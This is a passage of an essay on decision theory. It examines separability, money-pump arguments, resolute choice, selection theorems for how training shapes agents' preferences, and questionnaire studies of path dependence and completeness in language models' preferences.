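Thornley's agent gives up the Fabergé egg for the wedding album and then refuses to trade the album for the egg minus a dollar. If it had started with the album, it might have accepted the same trade. Many decision theorists would call this a mistake, because the agent can no longer have the egg without losing a dollar. They rely on a principle Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, under which whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point in the decision tree.

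Under separability, rejected options don't count in a present choice, just as sunk costs don't. *Identifying Subtree Perfectness in Decision Trees* (2012) studies a closely related condition, that the best solution to a decision problem doesn't depend on any larger problem that contains it. This condition is convenient because it lets us solve a large tree by backward induction, starting from the last choices. Some philosophers also like that it excludes reasoning about what might have been.

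### Where money pumps use separability

The job candidate with cyclic preferences pays the dean $20 at the start because he predicts he would take contract C over A at the last offer. That prediction assumes separability. If he had turned down the earlier offers in order to keep A, and those refusals still counted at the last offer, he might refuse C and never need to pay.

Gustafsson's argument for Completeness also uses separability. Suppose an agent has the egg, and a trader will make up to four offers, leaving as soon as the agent accepts one:

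1. Keep the egg and pay $1.
2. Keep the egg and pay $2.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album minus a dollar.

Suppose an agent reasons backwards from the fourth offer. There it has a preferential gap between its two options, so by separability it may take either. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave it with the album minus $1, and couldn't leave it with anything it prefers to the album. So by the principle of precaution from the previous section, it takes the album. The second offer is then a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, and again the agent may take either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave it with the egg minus $2, and couldn't leave it with anything it prefers to the egg minus $1. By the same principle, it accepts the first offer and pays $1 for an egg that it could have kept for free by refusing all four offers.

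An agent that remembers what it has turned down can avoid this. Once it has refused the album, it won't take the album minus a dollar, so refusing the third offer carries no risk. Similarly, it won't pay $2 once it has refused to pay $1.

Gustafsson's defence of precaution uses separability again. If an agent swaps the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, at least one of the two choices must be irrational. By separability, it can't be the second, since the agent has no preference between its remaining options, so it must be the first. He adds that the rationality of a choice can't depend on what actually happens later, so the first swap is irrational even if the agent then keeps the album.

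### Hammond's argument for Independence

The economist Peter Hammond reaches the same axioms without a trader. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, considers a rule that specifies which options are acceptable at every choice point of every decision tree. The rule always accepts at least one option, and it meets three conditions:

- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same consequences achievable, the same consequences are acceptable in both.
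- Consistency: at any choice point, the rule accepts the same options as it would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
- Unrestricted domain: the rule applies to every finite tree with consequences of the relevant kind.

The Consistency condition introduces the assumption of separability. To derive Independence, we compare two decision trees. In the "late choice" tree, the agent has probability p of reaching a choice between A and B, and otherwise gets C. In the "early choice" tree, it chooses at the start between the lotteries {pA, (1−p)C} and {pB, (1−p)C}.

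1. Suppose the agent prefers A to B when these are its only options.
2. By Consistency, it also chooses A over B in the late choice tree, if it gets to choose. Its behaviour in that tree therefore produces the lottery {pA, (1−p)C}.
3. Both trees make the same two lotteries achievable. By Consequentialism, the agent must also choose {pA, (1−p)C} in the early choice tree.

The same reasoning works for indifference, and together these give Independence. C makes no difference because, by the time the agent chooses between A and B, C is on a branch that it can no longer reach. (The probability p has to be above zero, or the agent would never face the choice.)

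The conditions also rule out cyclic preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. When all three are available, at least one must be acceptable under the rule, say A. Now suppose the agent can either take B immediately or go on to choose between A and C. By Consequentialism, A must still be acceptable, but by Consistency the agent would choose C over A. A similar tree produces the same contradiction if the acceptable option is B or C.

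Hammond gets Completeness from his definition of preference, on which an agent weakly prefers A to B if A is acceptable when they are the only two options. At least one option is always acceptable under the agent's decision rule, so the agent weakly prefers at least one of any two options to the other. A commenter on a forum summary of *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* objected that this shows only that we can represent the agent's behaviour as satisfying Completeness. The objection is right about the definition, but Hammond's other conditions do restrict agents with gaps in their preferences.

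Suppose an agent can have the egg, the album, or the egg minus a dollar, and accepts either of the first two but not the third. It can take the egg now or go on to choose between the album and the egg minus a dollar. Consequentialism allows it to end up with the album, so it may go on. Consistency then allows it to take the egg minus a dollar, because it has a preferential gap between that and the album. But Consequentialism forbids it to end up with the egg minus a dollar. Thornley's agent avoids the contradiction by violating Consistency.

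If we also require that small changes in probability do not abruptly change what is acceptable, the agent maximizes expected utility. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, gives a refined version in which an agent may revise its plans and only its actual moves count. Each move depends only on the tree that remains. Completeness, Transitivity and Independence again follow, and he concludes that preferences that violate Independence are irrational. But this separability is now part of the definition of behaviour, so the argument gives someone who rejects separability no reason to change their mind.

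### One treat and two children

Hammond names the economist Mark Machina among those whose work his theorem opposes. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), Machina argues against the separability assumption with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to one of them outright. The parent with the concert ticket in the first section is in the same position. Preferring the toss violates Independence, under which a toss between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either.

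Suppose the coin favours her daughter. Her son points out that she preferred a toss to giving his sister the treat, so she should toss again. If only what is still possible counts, he's right, because she has the same options as before. He could repeat the argument after every toss he lost, and his sister could do the same. But the mother doesn't want to toss again, because her son has already had his chance. On Machina's view, a risk that someone has already borne is used up but still relevant to the present choice.

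We can describe the mother's preferences in two ways. We can include the toss in the outcome, so that "my daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" is better than "my daughter gets the treat because I picked her". She then satisfies separability, because the outcomes she can still reach have changed. Or we can keep the simpler outcomes and say that separability is false. She behaves the same way under both descriptions.

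Hammond's Consequentialism requires outcomes to include anything that ought to affect a decision, even the decision process, so it supports redescribing them. But redescription makes his third condition hard to meet. "My daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" can't be an outcome in a tree without a coin toss, so we can't build all the trees his proofs need. The limits on redescription from the second section also apply, though fairness is a better reason than most for splitting an outcome.

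Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain the mother's preference by saying that a chance of getting a good can be valuable in itself, so a 50% chance can be worth more than half the good's value. They test this on a harder case with three people. You can give a good to Robbie or toss a coin to decide which of two others gets it, which slightly reduces its value to the winner. You prefer the toss because it spreads the chances more evenly. But once the coin has landed, giving the good to Robbie would avoid the small loss. If you considered only future outcomes, you would give it to him, and if you foresaw that, you wouldn't toss the coin.

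Bradley and Stefánsson reply that giving the good to Robbie after the toss would destroy the benefit you had given the others, so someone who cares about fair chances would carry out the plan. Similarly, they say the mother refuses to toss again because doing so only when her daughter wins would raise her son's overall chance to three-quarters and lower her daughter's to one-quarter.

This doesn't cover a mother who would toss again whoever won, since that would leave the chances even. A footnote gives another reason for her to stop, which is that the winner owns the good once the coin has landed.

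Bradley and Stefánsson don't reject separability in every case. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green in unknown proportions. Someone who prefers known chances would rather bet on "black or green" than on "red or green", because the first has a known two-thirds chance. If this person then learns that the ball isn't green, the chance of black is no longer known. Bradley and Stefánsson see no reason to stick to the original bet, because its known chance created no lasting benefit. On their view, the past should count only if it has left behind something the agent values.

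### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, turns Allais's problem into a small tree. Someone will draw one ball from an urn containing balls numbered 1 to 100. You can take a safe option now, or wait. If you wait and the ball is between 1 and 11, you learn this and choose between a sure $1 million and a gamble. The possible plans pay as follows:

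| Plan | Ball 1 | Balls 2–11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the safe option | $0.9m | $0.9m | $0.9m |
| Wait, then take the sure million | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Wait, then gamble | $0 | $5m | $1m |

Like many of Allais's subjects, the person in the example starts out preferring a certain million to the plan that ends in the gamble. But if they learn that the ball is between 1 and 11, they prefer the gamble, which now has a 10 in 11 chance of paying $5 million. What they do depends on how they plan:

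- A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now, without asking whether they will follow it. They wait, intending to take the million, and then gamble.
- A sophisticated chooser predicts that they would gamble. They prefer the safe option to that plan, so they take it.
- A resolute chooser waits, and then takes the million because that was the plan.

The sophisticated chooser follows a dominated strategy. They get $100,000 less than the resolute chooser whichever ball comes up. Avoiding this loss is the main attraction of resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended in 1990.

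Resolute choice conflicts with separability. If waiting paid nothing for balls 12 to 100, the same person would from the start prefer the plan that ends in the gamble to the one that ends in the sure million. So whether a resolute chooser takes the gamble or the sure million after waiting depends on what they would have won if one of balls 12 to 100 had been drawn.

### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

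Gustafsson thinks that resolute choice seems plausible only until someone explains how it works. He finds six explanations in the literature and rejects all of them:

| Approach | Why the agent sticks to its plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-Preferential | It follows the plan even when it prefers not to | Its preferences already cover everything it cares about, so this is irrational |
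| Revision | Adopting the plan changes its preferences | If it has to replace its preferences to avoid exploitation, the old ones still seem irrational |
| Constraint | Adopting the plan makes it unable to deviate | People can still deviate from their plans |
| Second-Order | It has a higher-level preference for sticking to plans | This belongs in its overall preferences |
| Fine-Grained | Sticking to the plan is part of the outcome | Having once adopted a plan is no reason to follow it |
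| Conservative | It follows the plan unless it prefers to deviate | It is hard to see what would be irrational about deviating |

He also objects that revising preferences and binding oneself are extra options, which the original decision tree doesn't contain. If we add them, we can also attach a penalty large enough to make the agent reject them, and it then faces the original money pump.

The Counter-Preferential and Conservative approaches show why separability matters more to some agents than to others. To keep contract A without paying, the candidate with cyclic preferences has to refuse C at the last offer, even though he strictly prefers C to A. An agent that has the egg and refuses the album minus a dollar isn't acting against any preference, because it has a preferential gap between the two and uses its past only to choose between them. Thornley's and Petersen's rules, from the previous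 section, both work this way.

Gustafsson accepts that his objection to acting against a preference doesn't apply to the Conservative Approach. He argues instead that an agent that planned to keep the egg could rationally take the album minus a dollar at the fourth offer. The agent had rejected the plan of ending up with the album minus a dollar only because the album itself was available, and by the fourth offer it no longer is.

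This may be right, but the agent only needs to know that it won't deviate from its plan, even if deviating would be rational. If it reliably sticks to its plans whenever it has a gap, it can keep the egg and refuse to pay the $1. Gustafsson notes that an agent can follow the Conservative Approach without violating separability, as long as we don't also say that rationality requires the approach. He would still object to relying on a tie-breaking habit. But his argument concerns whether incomplete preferences are rational, and whether the agent loses money depends on what it does.

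### Following the policy that was best in advance

A more radical view is that an agent should always follow the policy that would have been best in advance, even if it never adopted that policy. Updateless decision theory, which came out of discussions on LessWrong in 2009, is based on this view. Suppose someone who predicts your choices reliably tosses a coin. On heads, they ask you for $100. On tails, they give you $10,000 if they predicted that you would pay on heads. A policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 on average. But once the coin has landed heads, paying gets you nothing, so separability implies that you should refuse, even though you should pay according to the policy view.

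Without such a predictor, an expected-utility maximizer never has to choose between the two views. If a tree has two branches with probabilities p and 1−p, the value of a plan is

p × (expected utility in one branch) + (1−p) × (expected utility in the other)

Changing what the agent would do in one branch changes only that branch's part of the expected-utility sum, so the best plan in advance is also best at each later point the agent might reach. For people who make the common choices in Allais's problem, the value of a plan isn't a sum of separate parts for each branch.

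The policy view also supports carrying out John and David's contract. If a single agent with both their utility functions ends up with mushroom, it should swap the mushroom for anchovy because the swap was part of the best policy.

An agent that chooses a whole policy once and sticks to it can't be led into a loss one trade at a time. The money-pump argument for Independence has little force against such an agent, since it can rank policies in the Allais pattern and still carry out the one it ranks highest. Cyclic preferences are harder to defend this way, because if the candidate can plan to end up with any of the three contracts, he prefers some other plan to whichever one he picks.

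Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, give a more general reason to doubt that avoiding losses leads to expected utility. They formally define invulnerability to money pumps and a requirement they call maximal opportunism, and show that behaviour can meet both without satisfying any of the usual consistency assumptions. *On money pumps* adds two further conditions to maximal opportunism to derive a ranking of options and the Sure-Thing Principle. An argument from money pumps to expected utility therefore needs some other premise about how choices relate to each other, and Hammond and Gustafsson use separability.

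### Path-dependent agents with and without separability

If we accept separability, the case against cyclic preferences stands, and so does Hammond's case for Independence. Agents with gaps can't claim that rationality requires them to remember what they turned down, so they are open to Gustafsson's argument for Completeness. But the pizza agent is still safe from money pumps, because the proof of its safety depended only on which trades it makes, and separability permits it to keep its topping whenever it has a gap. The promise-keeper and the mother can still satisfy separability if we include the promise or the toss in the outcome.

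If we reject separability, Hammond's proof no longer works, and neither do Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for Completeness and Independence. An agent with gaps in its preferences can then treat its past as a reason for its choices, and the mother can refuse to toss the coin again without our having to redescribe the outcomes. The candidate with cyclic preferences gains less, because he still has to turn down a contract he prefers.

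Rejecting separability also does little for the traveller who plans at home to go on from Philadelphia to New York, but prefers Boston once he has stopped in Philadelphia. If he is naive, he ends up in Boston, and if he is sophisticated, he may pay at home for a ticket that he can't change. Rejecting separability lets him be resolute instead, but then he has to go to New York when he would rather go to Boston.

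## What kind of preferences would training select for?

Training changes an agent to make its behaviour score higher, whether or not rationality requires separability. A single numerical score ranks all the results the agent produces in training, so it pushes the agent towards complete preferences over them. But no theorem shows that training removes path dependence in general, and an agent that can't observe everything that matters may need to make path-dependent choices to score well.

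### Selection instead of self-repair

Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) proposed a research programme to find and prove selection theorems. Such a theorem describes an agent's type signature, Wentworth's term for what kinds of things the agent's goals and beliefs are and what they take as input.

Theorists disagree about what the inputs to a utility function should be. According to *Selection Theorems*, coherence theorems use the outcomes of bets, AI researchers often use states of the world or whole trajectories, and human goals seem to be about hidden variables in people's models of the world. The choice matters because preferences that are path-dependent when defined over states can be stable when defined over trajectories.

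The usual coherence argument relies on a capable agent repairing itself. Thornley pointed out that a short-sighted agent has no reason to do this. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* similarly noted that an agent with cyclic preferences that thinks only about the current trade gets what it wants every time, even as it runs out of money. We can still expect such agents to be rare if an outside process penalizes their losses.

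That process could be stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, which makes many small changes to the network's parameters to improve its score. Thornley accepts that stochastic gradient descent might make complete preferences hard to avoid, but he thinks coherence arguments don't show this.

*Selection Theorems* acknowledges that coherence theorems and Wentworth's committee argument don't directly concern selection, so we need a different proof to show what training would select for. The existing arguments show only that another strategy dominates the agent's. All else equal, we would expect selection to favour the dominating strategy, but it may not if small changes can't reach that strategy or if the strategy helps only in situations that rarely come up.

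### One number for every episode

In reinforcement learning, an agent plays through many episodes, and a reward function gives each one a total score. The training algorithm makes the actions in high-scoring episodes more likely. For any two episodes, either one scores higher or they score the same, so the scoring has no preferential gaps.

Suppose we train the pizza agent with a score that counts money and values pepperoni and mushroom equally. The agent has mushroom, and someone offers it pepperoni and a penny in exchange. It usually refuses, but when it accepts by chance, it scores a penny more, so training makes accepting more likely. The same happens with offers to swap back for another penny. The agent eventually accepts both offers and gets the two cents it used to miss.

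This argument doesn't depend on an exploiter or a dominated strategy. It also doesn't require the designer to have thought about how the toppings compare, because any reward function that covers both implies a comparison between them.

### Losses are easier to unlearn than missed gains

Training can still miss a sure gain if the first step towards it looks bad. Suppose the score values mushroom at five cents more than pepperoni. The agent starts with mushroom and can swap it for pepperoni and a penny, then swap back for another penny. The first swap lowers its score by 4 cents and the second raises it by 6. If it accepts the first offer with probability a and the second with probability b, its expected gain is

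a(6b − 4)

Raising a, the probability of accepting the first offer, improves the score only if b, the probability of then accepting the second, is above ⅔. If both probabilities start at 0.1 and we repeatedly adjust them in the direction that most improves the score, a falls to zero before b reaches even 0.11. The agent then never gets the second offer, so b stops changing, and the trained agent turns down a guaranteed two cents.

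The result is different if some episodes start with pepperoni. In those episodes the agent learns to accept mushroom and a penny, because that swap is worth 6 cents on its own. Once b is above ⅔, the other swap is worth making too. The agent then learns to accept both offers, as long as it still occasionally tries the first.

Training removes losing cycles more easily. Suppose the agent starts with pepperoni, and a trader charges it a penny for each swap. After the fee, swapping to mushroom raises its score by 4 cents, and swapping back lowers it by 6. If the agent makes the first swap with probability a and then swaps back with probability b, its expected gain is a(4 − 6b) cents. Under the same method of adjustment, the agent ends up either keeping the mushroom or never making the first swap, and it doesn't lose money in either case.

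An agent that can always refuse a trade can avoid a losing series of trades by changing one choice and refusing the first trade. To get a gain it has been missing, it may have to change several choices at once. We should therefore expect training to teach agents to avoid sure losses more reliably than it teaches them to take sure gains. This fits Soares's admission that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps.

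### What the score leaves open

The score affects an agent's preferences only through the situations that come up in training. If an offer of two cents appears once in a million episodes, refusing it lowers the average score by two millionths of a cent, which random variation in training could easily hide. If the offer never appears, a tendency to refuse it doesn't affect the score. The agent may treat an unfamiliar trade like the ones it has seen, but this depends on how the network generalizes.

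When options tie in score, the agent's choice between them can also depend on its history. If both toppings score the same and nobody offers money, keeping the current topping is as good as any other policy. Offering a penny breaks the tie only if the score counts pennies. Many training tasks give 1 for success and 0 for failure, so every way of succeeding scores the same, and an agent trained on such a task can let its past determine which one it uses.

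A path-dependent policy can even be the best one if the score depends on history. Suppose a person grades an AI assistant's whole conversation and takes off points if the assistant breaks an earlier promise. The best reply depends on what the assistant promised, even if the final request is the same. The assistant can have complete preferences over conversations while its preferences over replies are path-dependent. A commenter on Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024) gives a human example in which Bob wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act with honour at all times.

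### When the best policy has to remember

An agent also needs to remember its past when it can't see everything relevant to its choice. Suppose a delivery robot passes a sign showing which of two bridges is closed, and later reaches a junction where it can't see either bridge. The junction looks the same every day, but the correct turn depends on the sign. An observer who records only the junction will think the robot's preference between left and right depends on its route, like the traveller's preference between New York and Boston.

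Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove that a successful agent must use memory in cases like this. They consider environments that differ in some hidden way, which the agent has to work out from its own experience. In two of these environments, every nearly optimal policy reaches the same visible state with probability at least ρ. At that state, the good actions in one environment are different from the good actions in the other, and any other action costs at least g. Suppose the agent's value in both environments is less than

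½ · ρ · γᵀ · g

below the best possible, where γ is the discount factor and T is the latest time at which it may reach the state. The contents of its memory at that state must then have different distributions in the two environments. Otherwise it would choose each action with the same probability in both, and in at least one of them it would choose wrongly at least half the time.

Suppose the robot always reaches the junction, and a wrong turn reduces its reward by 10, or 9 after discounting. The threshold is then 4.5. If the robot gets within 0.9 of the best possible value whichever bridge is closed, and each bridge is equally likely to be closed, someone who could read only the robot's memory could identify the closed bridge at least 90% of the time.

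In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) continues Wentworth's programme and proves a similar result about average performance. The agent bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an event has a 90% chance after one history and a 10% chance after the other. An agent that has the same memory after both histories wins half of its bets on average, when it could have won 90%, so it falls 44% short of the best possible result. If such cases make up a tenth of the tests, its average shortfall is at least 4.4%.

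This kind of path dependence is compatible with maximizing expected utility. The robot always wants to deliver the parcel, and its past matters only as evidence about the bridges. So a choice that changes with the route doesn't show that an agent lacks a utility function, and we shouldn't expect training to eliminate such choices.

### Selecting against dominated results

Selection might also favour complete preferences by penalizing dominated results, without using a score that compares every option. Thornley's earlier example tests this idea. The agent can't tell which of two sweetening pumps it faces, and choosing A means missing A⁺ in the first, while choosing B means missing B⁺ in the second. If the pumps are equally likely, fixing the agent's choice leaves the chance of a dominated result at 0.5. The following table shows what the agent gets when the first pump has a probability of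 0.6, assuming that it takes the sweetened option whenever it can:

| Policy | A | A⁺ | B | B⁺ | Chance of a dominated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A or B at random | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Always choose A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Always choose B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Foresee the later offer | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Compared with choosing at random, always choosing B replaces some A with A⁺, but also some B⁺ with B. Thornley points out that this isn't clearly an improvement, since it could be worse overall if the difference between B⁺ and B matters much more than the difference between A⁺ and A.

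Thornley also shows that minimizing dominated results can be a mistake even for an agent with complete preferences. Suppose the agent chooses between A and a worse option, A⁻. If it chooses A⁻, it has a 0.6 probability of getting A⁺ and otherwise keeps A⁻. Choosing A⁻ instead of A reduces the chance of a dominated result from 0.6 to 0.4. But if A is worth 10, A⁺ is worth 11, and A⁻ is worth 0, it also reduces the average result from 10 to 6.6. Training that used these values as scores would favour choosing A.

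In the original example, the agent needs foresight to get its chance of a dominated result below 0.4. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* found it odd that selection would optimize an agent to avoid dominated strategies but not to look ahead. This seems right where the agent can learn to tell the pumps apart, but it supports Thornley, because an agent that looks ahead can follow his Caprice Rule and keep its preferences incomplete. So penalizing dominated results favours foresight, and the pressure towards complete preferences comes from the score, which has to assign a number to both A and B.

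### What the existing theorems deliver

According to *Understanding Selection Theorems*, a selection theorem typically assumes part of an agent's type signature and derives other parts. Some of the results closest to a selection theorem for preferences assume a utility function, and others don't mention one.

If there are finitely many possible circumstances and policies, and we may also choose between policies at random, then every undominated policy maximizes the average score for some probabilities of the circumstances. This is the complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

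For example, suppose one policy scores 10 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and another scores 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. A third scores 6 either way, so it has the highest expected score if the chance of rain is between 0.4 and 0.6. If the third policy scored only 4, tossing a coin to choose between the first two would dominate it, because the coin toss averages 5 whether or not it rains.

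The theorem derives probabilities but takes utilities as given, which is why Thornley, in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, doesn't count it as a coherence theorem. This is reasonable when a training process supplies the utilities as scores, but a policy can still respond to everything the agent has observed, including the path it took.

Wentworth and Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) does exclude a version of the pizza agent. In their setting, nothing happens by chance and only the agent's final state has value. Suppose the agent could move to either X or Y from two different states, and chooses X from one and Y from the other. If both choices are optimal, the final states reached through X and Y must be equally valuable. Some policies imply so many of these equalities that they can be optimal only if every final state has the same value, in which case every other policy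 is optimal too. Their example is an agent that always stays where it is, although it could go anywhere.

We can apply the same reasoning to the pizza agent when it has one trade left:

1. It keeps mushroom when it could have pepperoni, and keeps pepperoni when it could have mushroom. The two must be equally valuable.
2. It keeps mushroom when it could have pepperoni and a penny, and keeps pepperoni and a penny when it could have mushroom. These must be equally valuable too.
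3. Pepperoni is therefore worth the same with or without a penny.

So the pizza agent can't be optimal if the score depends on what it ends up with and counts pennies. If it only has to be nearly optimal, the values only have to be nearly equal, so it might refuse pennies but not large sums.

Training that scores only the final result, such as whether a program passes its tests, resembles this setting. But the proof fails if the agent can't see the whole state. And if we can reward intermediate steps, any policy is optimal for some rewards. The theorem also doesn't restrict Wentworth's traveller once we count a city reached by different routes as different cities, because no two routes then offer the same pair of options. A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* asked why we should expect a superintelligence to come from such a restricted set of utility maximizers. We can't answer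 this from the theorem, which only shows which policies could be optimal.

*Coherence of Caches and Agents* applies similar reasoning to an agent that has learned to estimate the best final score it can reach from each state. These estimates should satisfy the Bellman equation, under which the value of a state equals the highest value among the states that the agent can reach next:

V(s, t) = max V(s′, t + 1)

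According to *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, an agent whose estimates break this equation doesn't maximize any utility function over final states. This is slightly too strong, because adding 1 to every estimate at one time step breaks the equation without changing any choice. The post also has an example based on choices instead of estimates. If an agent picks a cookie over pizza, pizza over a carrot, and a carrot over a cookie, then any value function that fits these choices must give all three the same value. If we also require the agent to choose at random between equal options, no value function fits.

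According to the post, corrupted estimates affect an agent's success only when the agent reaches the states they describe. Corrupted estimates for states that rarely come up in training can therefore persist.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, by which they mean an estimate of the probability that an action in one state leads to another state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term "world model" for many different things.

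They find this probability by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot will try a sticky lock 100 times. Its first action commits it either to opening the lock at most k times or to opening it more than k times. If each try has a 70% chance of success, a competent robot will switch from one commitment to the other when k is about 70. We can therefore estimate the probability from its choices alone. If the agent can handle goals with up to n steps and its success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in the estimate is at most

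√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this bound is about 0.07 when n = 101 and 0.02 when n = 1,001. An agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach in the next step needn't have a world model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act randomly and to environments they can only partly observe. Randomness makes the estimate less precise. With the same P and δ, the bound for goals with up to 201 steps rises from about 0.05 to 0.08.

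None of this gives the agent a utility function, since the goals come from outside the agent and Richens and colleagues assume no axioms of rationality. The goals they consider can also require path-dependent choices. If a robot has to visit a storeroom and then a loading bay, which way it should turn in the corridor between them depends on whether it has already been to the storeroom.

| Result | Does it yield a utility function? | Does it yield a world model? | Does it exclude path dependence? |
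|---|---|---|---|
| Complete class theorem | No, it assumes one and yields probabilities | No | No |
| *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* | Yes, over final states, if the policy is consistent enough | No | Only if the final states don't record the path |
| *Coherence of Caches and Agents* | It gives a test for one over final states | No | Only if the final states don't record the path |
| Richens and colleagues; Cifuentes | No | Yes | No, and some goals require it |
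| Nayebi | No | Yes, for the predictions that training tests | No, and hidden information can require it |
| Yamin and colleagues | No | Only if the agent's memory can also predict its success at extra test goals | No, and hidden information can require it |

### Candidates for a weaker theorem

The review comment on *Why Subagents?* suggested that the right selection theorem would involve something weaker than expected-utility maximization, but did not say what. The most modest candidate is that training eliminates cycles. *Agency and Coherence* argues that evolution does this, because replicators that never undo their own progress reach favourable situations more reliably than those that do. Once such replicators exist, they can exploit the others, which increases the pressure against cycles.

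To prove this for training, we would have to assume that losing money over a cycle of trades lowers the agent's score and that the agent can always refuse a trade. The whole cycle wouldn't have to appear in training, because if the agent ends up with the same goods and less money, at least one of the trades must have lowered its score, and training can correct that trade separately. But we would still need to show that each such trade comes up often enough for training to correct it.

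Another possibility is that training produces agents with a committee representation. This is harder to prove, because designers usually combine several criteria into one weighted score, and maximizing that score requires a single utility function. Designers could instead keep the scores separate and accept a change to the agent only if it lowers none of them. Training would then stop once every available change lowered at least one score, and the stopping point could depend on where training started.

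Even this wouldn't show that the agent itself behaves like a committee, because by Harsanyi's theorem an undominated policy still maximizes some weighted sum of the separate scores. A proof would have to show that the agent doesn't apply the same weights to new choices, and that it refuses trades in both directions when its criteria conflict.

The third candidate is that training leaves no cheaply found improvement on the training distribution, meaning the mix of situations that come up in training. We can write this as

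score(π′) ≤ score(π) + ε

for every policy π′ that the training algorithm can reach from the current policy π by a small change. The score is an average over the training distribution, and ε is the smallest improvement that the algorithm can detect. This is almost true by definition once training stops making progress. It also allows for the agent that turns down two sure cents because the first swap looks bad.

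To learn anything about preferences from this condition, we would need to know which changes a real training algorithm can find, how often each kind of trade comes up, and how the agent generalizes to trades it hasn't seen. To rule out unnecessary path dependence, we would also have to show that training removes memories that don't affect the score. Nayebi proves that two agents with nearly perfect scores on the same tests must remember equivalent things, but only by assuming that neither remembers more than the tests require. Without that assumption, an agent could pass every test and still remember something about its route that changes what it does in situations training never covered.

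## How path-dependent are the choices of present AI systems?

Large language models are much less likely to change an answer when they can see that they gave it. This is clear evidence of path dependence in their beliefs, but the evidence about their preferences is weaker. Their answers to questionnaires roughly fit a utility function, but the questionnaires force a choice and so can hide a preferential gap. When the models fail at long tasks, they often fail differently each time, which could be due to path dependence or ordinary randomness.

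### Fitting a utility function to a questionnaire

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer only "A" or "B". There were 500 outcomes, too many to compare every pair, so the researchers chose the pairs they expected to be most informative. They asked most questions ten times with the options in each order.

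They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Since a model doesn't always answer the same way, each outcome gets a normal distribution of utilities, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0, and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

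Larger models fitted this description better. If a model chose at random between the outcomes in each pair, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, but in the largest models fewer than 1% did. The utility these models gave a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its prizes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

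The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and the strongest included OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The post *Do LLMs Have Desires?* repeats the procedure on newer models and finds coherent preferences in all of them.

Mazeika and colleagues also conclude that preferences become more complete as models grow. But they measured decisiveness, meaning how reliably a model picks the same outcome when they repeat or reword the question. An agent with a preferential gap still has to answer "A" or "B", and it may give the same answer every time out of habit. As with revealed preference in general, forcing a choice produces complete answers even if the agent's preferences are incomplete.

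### Always answering "A"

When they had no clear favourite, GPT-4o often answered "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often answered "B", whichever outcome came first. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference when they have to choose. Counting such answers as a 50–50 split made the fitted utilities better at predicting the models' other choices.

In one example, GPT-4o was asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, with the options listed in both orders. It answered "A" in both orders, so it chose the money in one and the car in the other. When the amount was raised to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when the amount was lowered to $1,000, it took the car.

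This resembles the sweetening test from the first section, but the steps are too large to distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. If GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should take $3,001 over the car. If it has a preferential gap, it might keep answering "A" in both orders at $3,001, or even at $4,000. An extra $7,000 could settle the choice in either case. The finding about prediction doesn't distinguish them either, because an agent with a gap could also split its answers evenly.

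Letting models say that they can't compare two options may not solve the problem. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models from 2025 other agents' preferences, some of them incomplete, and asked what followed from those preferences. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open-weight OSS-120B.

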